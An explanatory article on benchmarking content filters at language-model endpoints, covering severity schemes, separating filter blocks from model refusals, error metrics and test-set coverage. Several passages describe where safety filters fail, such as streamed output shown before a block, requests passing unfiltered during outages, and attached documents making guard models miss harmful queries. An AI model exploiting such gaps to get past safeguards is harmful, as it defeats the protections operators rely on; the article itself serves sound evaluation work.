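# Automated benchmarks for content filters on language-model endpoints: hate, self-harm and violence

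## Content filters on model endpoints and what a benchmark measures

A content filter is a classifier that blocks or flags text by the kind of harm in it, such as hate, self-harm or violence. Companies that sell access to large language models usually run one at their endpoint, the address where customers' software sends prompts and receives responses. The filter checks each prompt on the way in and each response on the way out. It is separate from the model that writes the responses, though it may also be a language model. A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to work as a filter.

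Filters let some harmful text through and block some harmless text, such as a first-aid question that mentions a cut. Teams build automated benchmarks to measure how often each mistake happens. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each pairing a prompt, a response or a whole conversation with the outcome the team expects. A program called a test harness sends every item and tallies the results. Vendors leave part of this work to their customers. Microsoft, for example, trained and tested its text filters on eight languages, including English and Chinese, but tells customers to do their own testing in all cases.

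### One request, from prompt to response

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, is a good example because Microsoft documents each step. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a set of classification models first checks the prompt for four categories of content (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). They grade the text in each category as safe, low, medium or high, and Microsoft defines each of these severity levels in words. If the text reaches the threshold in any category, the request ends and the language model generates nothing. Otherwise the language model generates a response, which may be an answer or a refusal, in which the model itself declines to comply. The classifiers then apply the same kind of test to the response before the customer gets it.

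Microsoft sets the default threshold at medium for all four categories, for both prompts and responses, so the filter blocks text rated medium or high and allows text rated low. Customers can raise or lower the threshold separately for prompts and responses. They need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or to use "annotate only" mode, in which the filter reports severity levels but blocks nothing.

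The names of these settings are misleading. Microsoft now calls the whole arrangement a guardrail, and its overview describes the low threshold as "least restrictive", although a filter set to low flags the most text. Reported results are therefore clearer if they list the levels that the filter blocked.

The customer's software receives a different result depending on whether the filter blocks the prompt or the response. When the filter blocks a prompt, the call fails with HTTP 400, the web's standard code for a bad request, and the error carries the code "content_filter". When it blocks a response, the call succeeds with HTTP 200, but the "finish_reason" field is set to "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop" or "length", and the text is usually missing. If the response is streamed, however, the service delivers it in segments as the model produces them and stops only when the filter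 detects something, so the user may already have read the beginning.

According to the same documentation, a request goes through unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow. The software gets HTTP 200 and an ordinary response, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in the reply's filter results. A harness that ignores this message will record the outage as a failure to detect the item.

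According to Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*, Azure's reply can also include the filter's results, with one block for the prompt and another for the response. Each block gives a severity level and a true-or-false "filtered" mark for each category. These annotations are worth logging even when nothing was blocked, because an item that the filter graded low severity, and therefore passed, needs a different fix from one that it graded safe.

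### Severity levels and scores

Not every filter grades severity. OpenAI's free moderation service, which developers can call on any text, gives each category a true-or-false flag and a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the model is more confident the category applies. A sample result in OpenAI's *Moderation* shows hate at 0.95, violence at 0.12 and self-harm at 0.08. The 0.95 means the model is nearly certain that the text is hateful, but it doesn't measure how hateful the text is, so an obvious but petty insult can score higher than a veiled threat.

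The flag can also switch on at scores below 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes an image that the service flagged for violence at a score of about 0.35. Developers can ignore the flag and set their own score thresholds, but OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that these thresholds may need recalibrating. A team can use a benchmark to detect when they do.

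Developers who move from one system to the other want a conversion table. Jimstacy2 (2024), in *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, asked for one on Microsoft's support forum. A Microsoft employee replied that no direct mapping exists, but offered a rough one without supporting data, along with a more useful warning to test it.

Google's *Safety and content filters* defines a probability score, for how likely a response is to belong to a harm category, and a severity score, for how harmful the response might be. In its sample reply, one response scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content (graded high) and 0.43 for its severity (graded medium). The default blocking method on Google's enterprise platform uses both scores, but Google's *Safety settings* explains that the Gemini API for developers uses only probability. A filter set to block at "medium and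 above" therefore applies that threshold to severity on Azure and to probability on the Gemini API, so benchmark results for the two at "medium" may not be comparable.

### Three things a test can measure

A team can test the filter alone, without a model generating any answers, by giving it text that people have already labelled harmful or acceptable and comparing its output with the labels. *Aetheria* (2025), a paper on a moderation system in which several AI agents debate each item, tested Azure's filter this way as a baseline. The filter returned severity levels of 0, 2, 4 or 6 (safe, low, medium or high), and the paper counted any item at 2 or above as harmful. This is stricter than the default on an Azure OpenAI endpoint, where blocking starts at 4. The paper's figures for Azure apply to its own threshold, so a customer with default settings should expect fewer blocks, both correct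 and incorrect.

Testing the filter alone is also the only dependable way to test how it screens model responses. A cautious model seldom writes anything harmful, so in ordinary use the filter has few harmful responses to detect. The team has to write or collect harmful responses and submit them directly to the filter.

A team can test the model's refusals separately by sending harmful prompts with no filter in place and checking whether the model complies. This is simple with a downloadable model, but on Azure it requires the approval already mentioned. On the Gemini API, Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, although some built-in protections, including those for child safety, always stay on. A team that benchmarks one of these models at its default settings and reports on "Gemini's content filter" has therefore mostly measured the model.

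The last option is to test the whole endpoint with every layer switched on, as customers use it. This comes closest to what a user experiences, so managers probably ask for this result first. However, the result applies only to the configuration tested. If a customer builds an agent on an Azure model and gives the agent its own guardrail, Microsoft applies that guardrail in place of the model's, and a result from the model's endpoint no longer describes the product.

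Microsoft's classroom exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* shows that a model and its filter can respond differently to mild material. Students ask the model for an offensive joke about Scotsmen, which it may decline even though the default filter lets the request pass. They also ask what to do if they cut themselves, and the model should answer normally. Once they raise the filter to its strictest setting, it may block that question as a possible reference to self-harm. The question is a benign look-alike, an acceptable item that shares words or a subject with harmful ones, so blocking it would be an error caused entirely by the filter.

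### Recording which layer stopped an item

A harness can distinguish the layers if it records more than "stopped" or "answered". *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), which tests a filter called Jev around a small open model from the Qwen family, assigns each prompt one of four outcomes: answered, refused by the model, blocked at the input or blocked at the output. It uses 970 prompts, 720 harmful and 250 acceptable, drawn from two public test sets. One configuration checks responses only when the prompt's score falls in a middle band (0.3 up to 0.9). Responses to lower-scoring prompts go unchecked, so every item blocked at the output in this configuration had an uncertain score at the input. A team testing an Azure endpoint would want a fifth outcome for requests on which the filter never ran.

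Some harnesses count filter blocks as model refusals but record which were which. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an audit of whether models follow the safety policies they state, counts an Azure prompt block as a refusal but separately marks it as the work of the provider's filter. This is harmless as long as the published table includes the marker. Without it, a reader would think the model had refused a prompt that it never received.

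A block by the filter usually produces a code, but a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text that the harness has to detect. The Jev study searches each response for 14 typical phrases. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, looks for phrases such as "I cannot" in the first 20 characters, and a manual check found that its list caught every refusal in its data. Such lists are easy to apply, but a refusal in unexpected words is counted as an answer.

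Vendors' terminology can also lead to measurement errors. In Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stop reason "refusal" means that a classifier cut off the response, which is a filter block in the sense used here. It comes back as HTTP 200, so a harness that counts only errors will miss it. When Claude itself declines, the API returns normal text without that stop reason. The Gemini API uses a single error code, "safety", for both blocked inputs and blocked responses, so a harness cannot tell from the code which one was blocked.

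A refusal by the model and a block by an internal risk classifier can look identical from outside, and sometimes even the vendor has to guess which occurred. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Yoshioka (2025) described sending the name of a Japanese sweet to a model with all content filters switched off. The reply was "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", with the status "incomplete". A support moderator answered that this was likely a refusal by the model, but also mentioned an internal risk classifier in the same message.

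Counting filter blocks separately from model refusals matters because a good result for the whole endpoint can hide a weak filter behind a cautious model. Suppose that two endpoints each stop 192 of 200 harmful prompts, or 96%. At the first, the filter blocks 190 and the model refuses 2 of the remaining 10. At the second, the filter blocks only 120 and the model refuses 72 of the remaining 80. If both operators then switch to a model that refuses none of these prompts, the first endpoint still stops 190, but the second stops only 120, even though its filter hasn't changed. A team that had logged only the total could not have foreseen this drop.

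Conversely, a filter can make a model look better than it is. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested whether models would produce code containing links to scam sites, a different harm from those covered here, but the comparison is still relevant. Some providers' models looked significantly safer than others when filter blocks were counted, but the gaps narrowed or disappeared when the analysis kept only the prompts that drew code from every model. Part of that change may come from the choice of prompts, since dropping every blocked prompt leaves an easier set. *UniSAFE* found that GPT-5 gave non-harmful results more often than Gemini 2.5 on all tasks, and that most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were blocks or refusals. These do provide protection, but they are weaker evidence about what GPT-5 produces when it does respond with content.

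When the filter blocks a prompt, nobody learns how the model would have responded, so a single run of the whole endpoint cannot measure the model. The filter may also block an appropriate refusal because, as OpenAI points out, a refusal that discusses harmful content can itself be flagged. A harness would log that block as a harmful response caught. Azure normally withholds the blocked text, so the team would need annotate-only mode to see that it was a refusal.

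### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Three shares describe a filter's errors. A hypothetical service, the example endpoint, illustrates them. Its policy divides hate, self-harm and violence into six subcategories each. The team tests the filter alone on 200 harmful and 200 acceptable items.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 190 | 10 | 200 |
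| Acceptable items | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| Total | 196 | 204 | 400 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter blocks, which is 190 / 200, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it blocks, which is 6 / 200, or 3%. Each uses one row of the table. Precision uses the first column and is the share of blocked items that are harmful, which is 190 / 196, or 96.9%.

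Precision, unlike the other two measures, depends on the share of harmful items in the test, which the team chose to set at half. Harmful prompts are far rarer in live traffic, so the same filter's precision there would be much lower than the 96.9% measured on this test.

All three shares also apply to only one threshold, and every cell in the table may change if the team moves it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) tests the moderation model alone on labelled text and reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier would score 1. The model scores 0.875 for violence, 0.841 for self-harm and 0.790 for hate, but 0.673 for the subcategory of self-harm instructions. A developer can use these scores to see where a classifier is weak, but needs results like those in the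 table above to know how many harmful prompts will get through at a given setting.

### The steps of building a benchmark

In January 2026 the US standards agency put out draft guidance on automated benchmarks for comment. As NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it, the draft divides the work into defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. For a content filter the work breaks down further:

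1. Policy. The team writes down which categories and subcategories it covers and the severity level at which the filter should block.
2. Test items. It collects harmful items for each subcategory, along with benign look-alikes.
3. Labels. People decide whether each item is harmful under the policy, and how severe it is.
4. Run. The harness sends the items to the filter, the model or the whole endpoint, and logs the thresholds, the model version and the layer that stopped each item.
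5. Grading. Where a model has responded, a grader (an automated judge) decides whether the response breaks the policy. A test of the filter alone needs only a comparison with the labels.
6. Error rates. The team computes recall, false positive rate and precision for the filter, by subcategory as well as overall, and reports results for the model or the whole endpoint under their own names.
7. Decision. The team compares the results with its release gate, a rule that lets a new version ship only if they meet stated conditions.

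## Harm categories, subcategories and severity levels

Companies write content policies, such as a ban on encouraging self-harm, in ordinary language, but a benchmark needs labels that a program can compare with a filter's output. Somebody therefore has to turn the policies into a fixed list of labels, define each label, and decide which ones should lead to a block.

Labels can record the kind of harm, such as hate or violence, its degree, from a petty insult to a call for killing, and the speaker's purpose. Purpose matters because the same words about suicide might come from a novelist, a nurse, a bully or someone in danger. Schemes often combine all three in a single label, so a team that wants to block one purpose and allow another may have no filter setting that does so.

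### Three schemes

Microsoft defines its four severity levels the same way for prompts and responses. The classifier in Azure AI Content Safety, its standalone filtering service, grades text on a finer scale from 0 to 7. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*, the service can merge neighbouring grades in pairs, so that 2 and 3, for example, both become 2 (low). On the full scale, a team can see that a text graded 3 fell just below a threshold of medium.

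OpenAI's content filter has 13 labels, some of which are subcategories marked with a slash, such as "violence/graphic". A text can receive several labels. The scores measure confidence, so the only information about severity comes from which subcategories apply.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends a chat system prompts meant to draw out harmful responses, and a grader marks each response as violating or non-violating. According to *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, a team can run the benchmark on a bare model or on a system with its filters in place. The results therefore describe the model or the whole endpoint, not the filter alone.

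MLCommons lists twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, and suicide and self-harm. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines each hazard by what makes a response acceptable or unacceptable. The definitions for violence and self-harm are much the same. A response may describe the harmful act or give information about it, but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. The hazards have no severity levels. Annotators judge the response and use the prompt only as context, so these definitions do not determine whether a filter should have blocked the prompt.

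### Hate

The schemes differ most on who can be a target of hate. OpenAI reserves "hate" for attacks based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Hateful text about any other group, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Under AILuminate, a response may demean people for their profession, politics or criminal record, but not for "sensitive personal characteristics". Microsoft's hate category also includes harassment and bullying, and its example of low-severity hate is a personal insult that mentions no group.

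Even clear cases can fall into different categories under different companies' definitions. Microsoft's example of medium-severity hate is a claim that employers should not hire old people. OpenAI's definition of hate doesn't list age, so the same sentence would count as harassment at most. A team that used it as a hate item to test OpenAI's filter would probably record a miss because the two definitions differ, not because the filter failed.

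OpenAI built training data that varied the target of a statement, since the target can determine whether the statement is hateful. It filled sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, to make a hateful example, or an object, to make a safe one. Adding 69,000 such synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version of the model raised its average area under the precision-recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

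Microsoft rates stereotypes as low severity, dehumanising language as medium and calls for violence against a group as high. But low also includes "positive characterization or protection" of identity groups, while Microsoft's example of a safe text argues that police should not mistreat Black people. Two careful labellers could therefore grade the same anti-racist statement differently, as safe or as low severity. This makes no difference at the default threshold, but if a customer lowers the threshold to low, the filter could block the statement.

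The schemes differ less in how they treat quotation and teaching. AILuminate allows a response to report hateful views for educational purposes, provided the response treats the victims with respect. Microsoft grades slurs in dictionaries, research papers and direct media quotations as low severity, so the default filter passes them.

### Self-harm

OpenAI uses three labels for self-harm. "Self-harm" covers text that promotes, encourages or depicts it. "Self-harm/intent" covers text in which the speaker says they are harming themselves or intend to. "Self-harm/instructions" covers text that encourages self-harm or gives instructions or advice on it, so text that encourages self-harm fits both this label and "self-harm".

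In its definition of self-harm instructions, OpenAI mentions giving them but not asking for them. One of its examples for the separate category of illicit acts, "how to shoplift", reads like a request. OpenAI may intend requests to count for self-harm too, but a team writing test prompts has to decide this for itself.

Microsoft rates both seeking and providing instructions for self-harm as medium, or high when the act leads to death. Fictional characters planning suicide are rated low, and first-aid tips are rated safe. "Personal experiences" appear under both low and medium. The example at low is a bereaved person who has thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice, while "fantasies, desire, wishes" are medium. A message from someone who wants to hurt themselves and would like help fits both descriptions, and at the default threshold, whether they get a reply or an error depends on which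 rating is applied.

Microsoft and AILuminate conflict more sharply over eating disorders. Microsoft rates asking for or giving instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss as low severity, so both the request and the answer pass by default. Under AILuminate, a response that enables disordered eating is a violation. The two don't always contradict each other, since a crash diet isn't necessarily an eating disorder, and Ghosh and colleagues allow general information that anyone could find with a search engine. But an endpoint could produce a detailed starvation plan that passes the default filter as specified and fails AILuminate. The operator could set the self-harm threshold to low, but would then also block novels that mention suicide and people's accounts of seeking professional help.

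### Violence

OpenAI's "violence" label covers any text that depicts death, violence or physical injury, whatever the purpose, and "violence/graphic" covers graphic detail. A flag doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the content. In OpenAI's documentation, for example, a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. Threats fall under the threatening forms of hate and harassment, and advice on violent crime under "illicit/violent", so a team that tested only the two violence labels would miss much of what people mean by violent content.

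AILuminate's violence category, called violent crimes, covers only unlawful violence against people or animals. More is allowed in fiction. For example, a character may urge an accomplice to go through with a bank robbery, although a chatbot may not encourage its user to rob a bank.

Microsoft also allows for fiction, at its low severity level, but treats history more strictly. It grades references to genocide "without endorsement or glorification" as medium violence, along with neutral references to mass shootings and terrorist groups. The default filter should therefore block a factual paragraph about the Holocaust, which AILuminate would accept as information. Holocaust denial gets the same medium grade, under hate. However, Microsoft's definition of the safe level for violence lists education, media and history among its contexts, so a history lesson fits that level too.

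The definition of the high severity level includes content that "references" forced labour or stalking, with no exception for journalism. Under a literal reading, the filter would block a news report on forced labour even for a customer who blocks only the highest level. The classifier may well handle such texts better than the definition implies, which is a good reason to include them in the benchmark.

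The expected outcome for these texts depends on whose policy the benchmark follows. Suppose a school runs a history tutor on Azure, and the filter blocks a lesson on genocide. The block counts as correct if the team uses Microsoft's severity levels, but as a false positive if it labels the lesson under the school's policy.

### Where kind, degree and purpose get mixed

The medium level for violence on Microsoft's scale includes a neutral historical reference, a text that blames a victim and a request for instructions to hurt someone. These differ far more in purpose than in degree, but because they share a level, no severity threshold can block one and allow the others.

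The suffixes after the slash in OpenAI's labels make different kinds of distinction. "Graphic" and "threatening" mark degree, "intent" describes the speaker's state of mind, and "instructions" describes what the text could be used for. AILuminate defines violations mostly by purpose and ignores degree, so a response that approves of a punch and one that helps plan a massacre each count as one violation.

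A team that writes its own labels can avoid much of this by recording each item's harm category, severity and purpose in separate fields. It can then work out the expected outcomes from whichever policy applies, and update them when the policy changes, without rereading every item.

### Moving labels from one scheme to another

Teams would like to reuse labelled data, and comparing filters requires some common set of labels. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, had to build one. LionGuard 2 is a content filter for Singapore, made by researchers at the government's technology agency and a local university. It has six categories (hateful, insults, sexual, violence, self-harm and misconduct), some with two severity levels. To compare it with other filters, they translated every filter's labels into these six. A few of the translations show the problem:

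| Filter | Its label | LionGuard 2's label |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | Hate | Insults, or hateful (levels 1 and 2) |
| Azure | Violence | Violence, or misconduct (level 2) |
| OpenAI | Hate/threatening | Hateful (level 2) and violence |
| OpenAI | Harassment/threatening | Violence |
| OpenAI | Self-harm/intent | Self-harm (level 1) |
| OpenAI | Self-harm/instructions | Self-harm (level 2) |
| Llama Guard | Violent crimes | Violence and misconduct (level 2) |
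| Llama Guard | Specialised advice | None |

Llama Guard is Meta's family of guard models, and its category names closely match AILuminate's. Where the table has "or", the original label doesn't contain enough information to choose, so someone has to reread the text. Tan and colleagues report no violence score for Azure in their results by category, although Azure has a violence category, probably because the translation is ambiguous.

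The self-harm rows match less closely than they appear to. In LionGuard 2, level 1 covers suicidal thoughts or encouragement of self-harm, and level 2 covers self-harm that is under way or imminent. Instructions for self-harm fit neither definition. Placing them at level 2 reasonably treats them as severe, but a filter trained to detect people in immediate danger may not detect instructions.

The definitions also depend on law and local custom. Tan and colleagues took their protected traits from Singapore's constitution and fair-employment guidelines, which include age but not sexuality. LionGuard 2 therefore classes abuse aimed at gay people as an insult, while OpenAI classes it as hate. The translation table maps all of OpenAI's "hate" to "hateful", so when OpenAI's filter correctly detects such abuse, the comparison by category records the detection under the wrong category.

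Converting the labels of existing benchmarks caused similar problems. The paper counts stereotypes as hateful when they come from BeaverTails, a public dataset of chatbot questions and answers, but as insults when they come from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of model refusals. The texts behind the two labels may differ enough to justify this, but a reader can't tell from the converted labels alone.

For their main results, Tan and colleagues avoided most of these choices by counting only whether a filter flagged a text under any relevant category. This works well for comparing overall blocking. Their scores by category are much lower, mostly between 30% and 70% across the filters. They attribute this to the difficulty of fine-grained labels, but the translation must also account for some of it.

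### Texts that break several rules

Many benchmarks allow only one label per text, but a single comment can insult a politician, mock her religion and threaten her. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such cases. Its first part has 1,400 texts, 980 of them unsafe, and 81% of the unsafe ones carry at least two labels. A language model produced many of the texts by merging fragments from public datasets. Three other models labelled the results, and human experts decided the cases on which all three disagreed. The twelve labels include insults, graphic violence and several targets of prejudice, but none covers self-harm.

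The researchers gave the texts to more than 20 general-purpose language models and asked each to list every violation. This tests the models as moderators and involves no commercial filter and no endpoint.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Micro-F1 pools all the labels, so the 575 insults count for far more than the 34 cases of drug abuse. Macro-F1 averages the separate scores for the twelve labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1 but only 0.54 on macro-F1, and other strong models had similar gaps. The macro figures are less certain because five of the twelve labels have fewer than 50 examples.

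Dong and colleagues also measured coverage, the average share of an unsafe text's true labels that the model found. A model that finds only the insult in a text with three violations scores one third for that text. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.81 and DeepSeek-v3.1 0.86. Most models wrongly labelled no more than 7% of the safe texts.

The paper's warning that incomplete labels may expose users to secondary risks is overstated for a filter that only blocks text, because one correct label is enough to trigger the block. Incomplete labels matter more when the operator handles categories differently. For example, a message that combines an insult with a statement of suicidal intent might need a human reviewer, and a filter that labels only the insult would send it to the wrong place.

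Multiple labels also complicate counting. If 20 of the example endpoint's 200 harmful items belong to two subcategories each, the subcategory totals add up to 220. If an item's only label is hate but the filter blocks it for violence, scoring by category counts a miss, even though no user saw the item. Logging the block and the reported categories separately avoids both problems.

### When the rules change

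The second part of GMP has 2,000 texts and tests whether a model can follow rules that depend on the setting. Dong and colleagues divide violations into five actions, such as insult or hate, and ten scopes, such as gender or nationality. They combined these into four sets of rules, each of which allows everything it doesn't forbid. For example, the rules for shopping reviews forbid general insults, but the rules for the live chat of a video-game tournament allow them and forbid only certain kinds of hate, insult and discrimination.

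GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the gaming rules, so the gaming rules allowed almost half of what it flagged in the game chat. The researchers suggest that models respond to offensive words instead of following the rules they are given.

That may be right, but some of the drop probably comes from the smaller share of violations in the set. General insults are the most common violation, with 591 cases, and allowing them leaves fewer violations to find. Suppose a model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of permitted texts. With 1,000 violations among 2,000 texts, its precision is 900 / 1,100, or 82%. If only 500 of the 2,000 are violations, precision falls to 450 / 750, or 60%, although the model is no worse at applying the rules. False positive rates for each set of rules would show how much of the drop comes from models applying the rules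 less accurately.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models from 0.58 to 0.61. Extended reasoning had mixed effects. DeepSeek-v3.1 improved from 0.60 to 0.65 on changing rules, but its macro-F1 on multiple violations fell from 0.57 to 0.47. Its average response time also rose from about 10 seconds to 70, which is far too slow for filtering live traffic.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b failed to return a usable answer for 92% of the texts in the first part, mostly because it returned nothing, and the researchers left it out of the main results. Teams that build guard models from general-purpose ones should count such failures separately from wrong labels. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

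### Following the policy and responding well

If a user writes that they want to hurt themselves, the message counts as medium-severity self-harm under Microsoft's definitions, so the default filter blocks it. A benchmark based on the same definitions scores the block as correct. The user, who may need help urgently, sees an error or whatever message the customer's software shows instead.

Raising the threshold to high would let the message through. It would also let through many requests for self-harm advice and many bullying messages that urge someone to self-harm, because Microsoft grades these as medium too.

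Because OpenAI labels self-harm intent separately from instructions, developers can send a message flagged for intent to a human reviewer or show crisis resources, and still block instructions. This depends on the classifier telling intent from instructions. In OpenAI's test of the filter alone, it performed poorly on instructions but much better on intent, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.826. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block automatically.

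AILuminate has a different kind of gap. It passes a curt refusal to a suicidal user because the refusal does not enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes how MLCommons brought in a team from Stanford's psychiatry-focused Brainstorm Lab to find unacceptable responses that ordinary annotators might miss. The team proposed grading the level of suicidal thinking in the prompt and judging the response against that level. MLCommons plans to add this to a later release.

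The example endpoint's team can address its part of the problem in the policy. Its six self-harm subcategories could be encouragement, instructions for self-injury, instructions for suicide, glorification, mockery of survivors and the promotion of disordered eating. None of these covers a person's account of their own distress, so such messages go into the benchmark as acceptable items, and each one the filter blocks raises the false positive rate. Tests of whole conversations should assess how well the model then answers them.

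## Coverage: choosing the test items

The example endpoint's policy has 18 subcategories, and its benchmark needs items for each of them, in the forms and languages that users are likely to use. Coverage is the share of these kinds of input that a test set samples adequately. A large test set can still have low coverage. For example, 10,000 English insults would not show how the filter handles a self-harm question in Thai.

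### A grid for the example endpoint

To measure coverage, a team can list the attributes that matter and treat each combination of their values as a cell in a grid. Suppose the example endpoint serves customers in eight languages. Its 18 subcategories, three harmful severity levels (low, medium and high), two kinds of text (prompts and responses) and eight languages make 18 × 3 × 2 × 8 = 864 cells. If the team decides that 50 items per cell are enough, it needs 43,200 items. Even then, a single item changes the recall measured in its cell by two percentage points.

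A test set of the same size can have far lower coverage. If the team put 432 items in each of 100 cells and none in the rest, the set would still have 43,200 items but would cover only 100 of the 864 cells, or about 12%.

At a medium threshold, the filter should allow low-severity items, so a third of the cells in the grid test whether it blocks too much.

The grid also leaves out attributes that may matter, such as whether a query comes with documents attached. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guard models on such queries, which occur in products that look up reference material before answering. Attaching harmless Wikipedia articles made the guard models more likely to label a query "safe", which reduced false positives but also made them miss harmful queries. A team whose customers attach documents would want to test each cell with and without them, which would double the grid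 to 1,728 cells.

### Cutting the grid down to a core set

Few teams have the resources to write and label 43,200 items, let alone run them after every small change. One way to cut the number is to use fewer items for less severe harms. With 50 items in each high-severity cell, 20 in each medium-severity cell and 10 in each low-severity cell, the example endpoint's total drops to 23,040.

The team can reduce the number of cells more by covering pairs of attribute values instead of all combinations. Each value of one attribute then has to appear at least once with each value of every other attribute, so every subcategory appears in every language, every language at every severity level, and so on. There are 18 × 8 = 144 pairings of a subcategory with a language, so the team needs at least 144 cells, and 144 are enough if it varies the severity and kind of text among them. For example, items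 that glorify self-harm might be high-severity prompts in English, medium-severity responses in Spanish and low-severity prompts in Thai. But the team can miss a fault that depends on three attributes at once, such as a filter's failure to detect high-severity glorification only in Thai.

A team can also keep a small core set, which the harness runs on every change to the filter, the thresholds or the model, and save the larger grid for major releases. The example endpoint's core set has 200 harmful items and 200 benign look-alikes for each subcategory, or 7,200 items. All the harmful items should be blocked under the policy. If the team spreads them across languages using the pairs method, each subcategory gets 25 harmful items in each of the eight languages. The totals of 200 per subcategory and 450 per language are enough for a useful result on each, but 25 items are too few to judge one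 subcategory in one language.

### Templates and commissioned writers

Sentence templates like those that OpenAI filled in for its training data take little work to use, and they make it easy to give every group the same number of items. They also make it easy to produce a very large test set with little variety, as the 2024 pilot of AILuminate shows. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, each describing an activity or a viewpoint. Inserting these into 32 templates produced 43,090 prompts of various kinds, such as asking how to do something, asking whether to do it, or stating an intention to do it.

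That is almost exactly the number of items in the example endpoint's full grid. But all the prompts were in English, and they were very unevenly spread:

| Category in the pilot | Fragments | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 100 | 27,250 |
| Violent crimes | 105 | 5,110 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 90 | 1,810 |
| All seven categories | 725 | 43,090 |

The three categories started with similar numbers of fragments. Hate ended up with 15 times as many prompts as self-harm mainly because the templates also swapped in the names of many protected groups. MLCommons graded each category separately, so the imbalance did not distort its results, which covered models without filters. But anyone who pooled the prompts to test a filter would mostly be measuring its performance on hate. The pilot's developers acknowledged that the method "is highly scalable but lacks diversity".

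For version 1.0, MLCommons paid outside suppliers to write new prompts. Ghosh and colleagues report that it chose three from more than 25 candidates and divided the work about equally among them. The practice and official sets were drawn at random from the same pool, and each has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 per hazard category. Developers can request the practice set, a tenth of which is public, but the official set stays hidden so that nobody can tune a system to it. Because the sets come from the same pool, a system that does much better on the practice set than on the official one has probably been tuned to the practice prompts. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

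The prompts represent two user personas. The naive user asks for harmful material outright, and the knowledgeable user knows a little about AI safety and may add misleading context. Neither is an expert attacker, and fixed test sets generally understate what determined attackers achieve. Each hazard category has 1,000 prompts, and each of the three suppliers wrote roughly 167 of them for each persona, so no single supplier's habits dominate.

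This design covers the hazard categories far more evenly than the pilot did, but the suppliers' quotas applied only to hazards and personas. A team with 18 subcategories would have to set quotas for those too. The lack of ordinary users is a more serious gap for anyone testing a filter, since both personas are malicious or vulnerable. The pilot had a third persona, a typical adult, with 5,040 benign prompts, although MLCommons lacked the resources to check for wrongful refusals. In version 1.0, an endpoint that blocked every prompt would produce no violations.

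### Text written by models

A language model can write thousands of items in a few hours, with more variety than templates offer. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write test cases for hate-speech classifiers and a second model to check that each case fitted its description.

The quality of such items depends on the language and on how much checking they get. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) compared templated items with model-written ones in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. An item counted as high quality only if all three native speakers who reviewed it agreed on the label and none found a problem. Of 16,415 templated items, 83% passed, compared with 72% of a sample of 400 model-written ones. The model-written items were also about 50% longer because of padding.

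Many of the model-written items also tested the wrong thing. The reviewers scored how well each item matched its intended test, and the averages ranged from 0.47 in Indonesian to 0.70 in Thai, out of a possible 1. An item meant to test negation that contains no negation may still have a correct label, but the team can't use it to measure how the filter handles negation.

Safety training can also make a model refuse to write the harmful half of the test set. Ng and colleagues chose their generator partly because it refused less often, and they warn that refusals may have skewed the items they got. If a generator writes mild hate but refuses to write severe hate, the high-severity cells end up with the fewest items.

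### Public datasets and live traffic

Public datasets cost almost nothing, but they follow the definitions and categories their creators chose. MLCommons wrote new prompts for its pilot partly because existing datasets had very few examples of some of its hazards. A filter's developers may also have trained it on a public dataset, in which case it may score well because it has memorized the test items.

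Live traffic shows what users write, including the spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences that commissioned writers tend to leave out. But if only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a tenth of those belong to a given subcategory, the team would have to read about two million prompts to find 200 in that subcategory.

Teams therefore often use a classifier to pick out likely candidates, which can bias the sample. To test GPT-4.5, OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations with scores from OpenAI's moderation service. For each of the service's categories, it chose the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest. This works for testing the model's behaviour, which was OpenAI's purpose, but not for measuring the moderation service's recall, because harmful messages that the service missed would have low scores and never enter the test set.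 A team can reduce this bias by choosing candidates with a different classifier, adding messages that users have reported, and reading a random sample of the messages that its filter passed.

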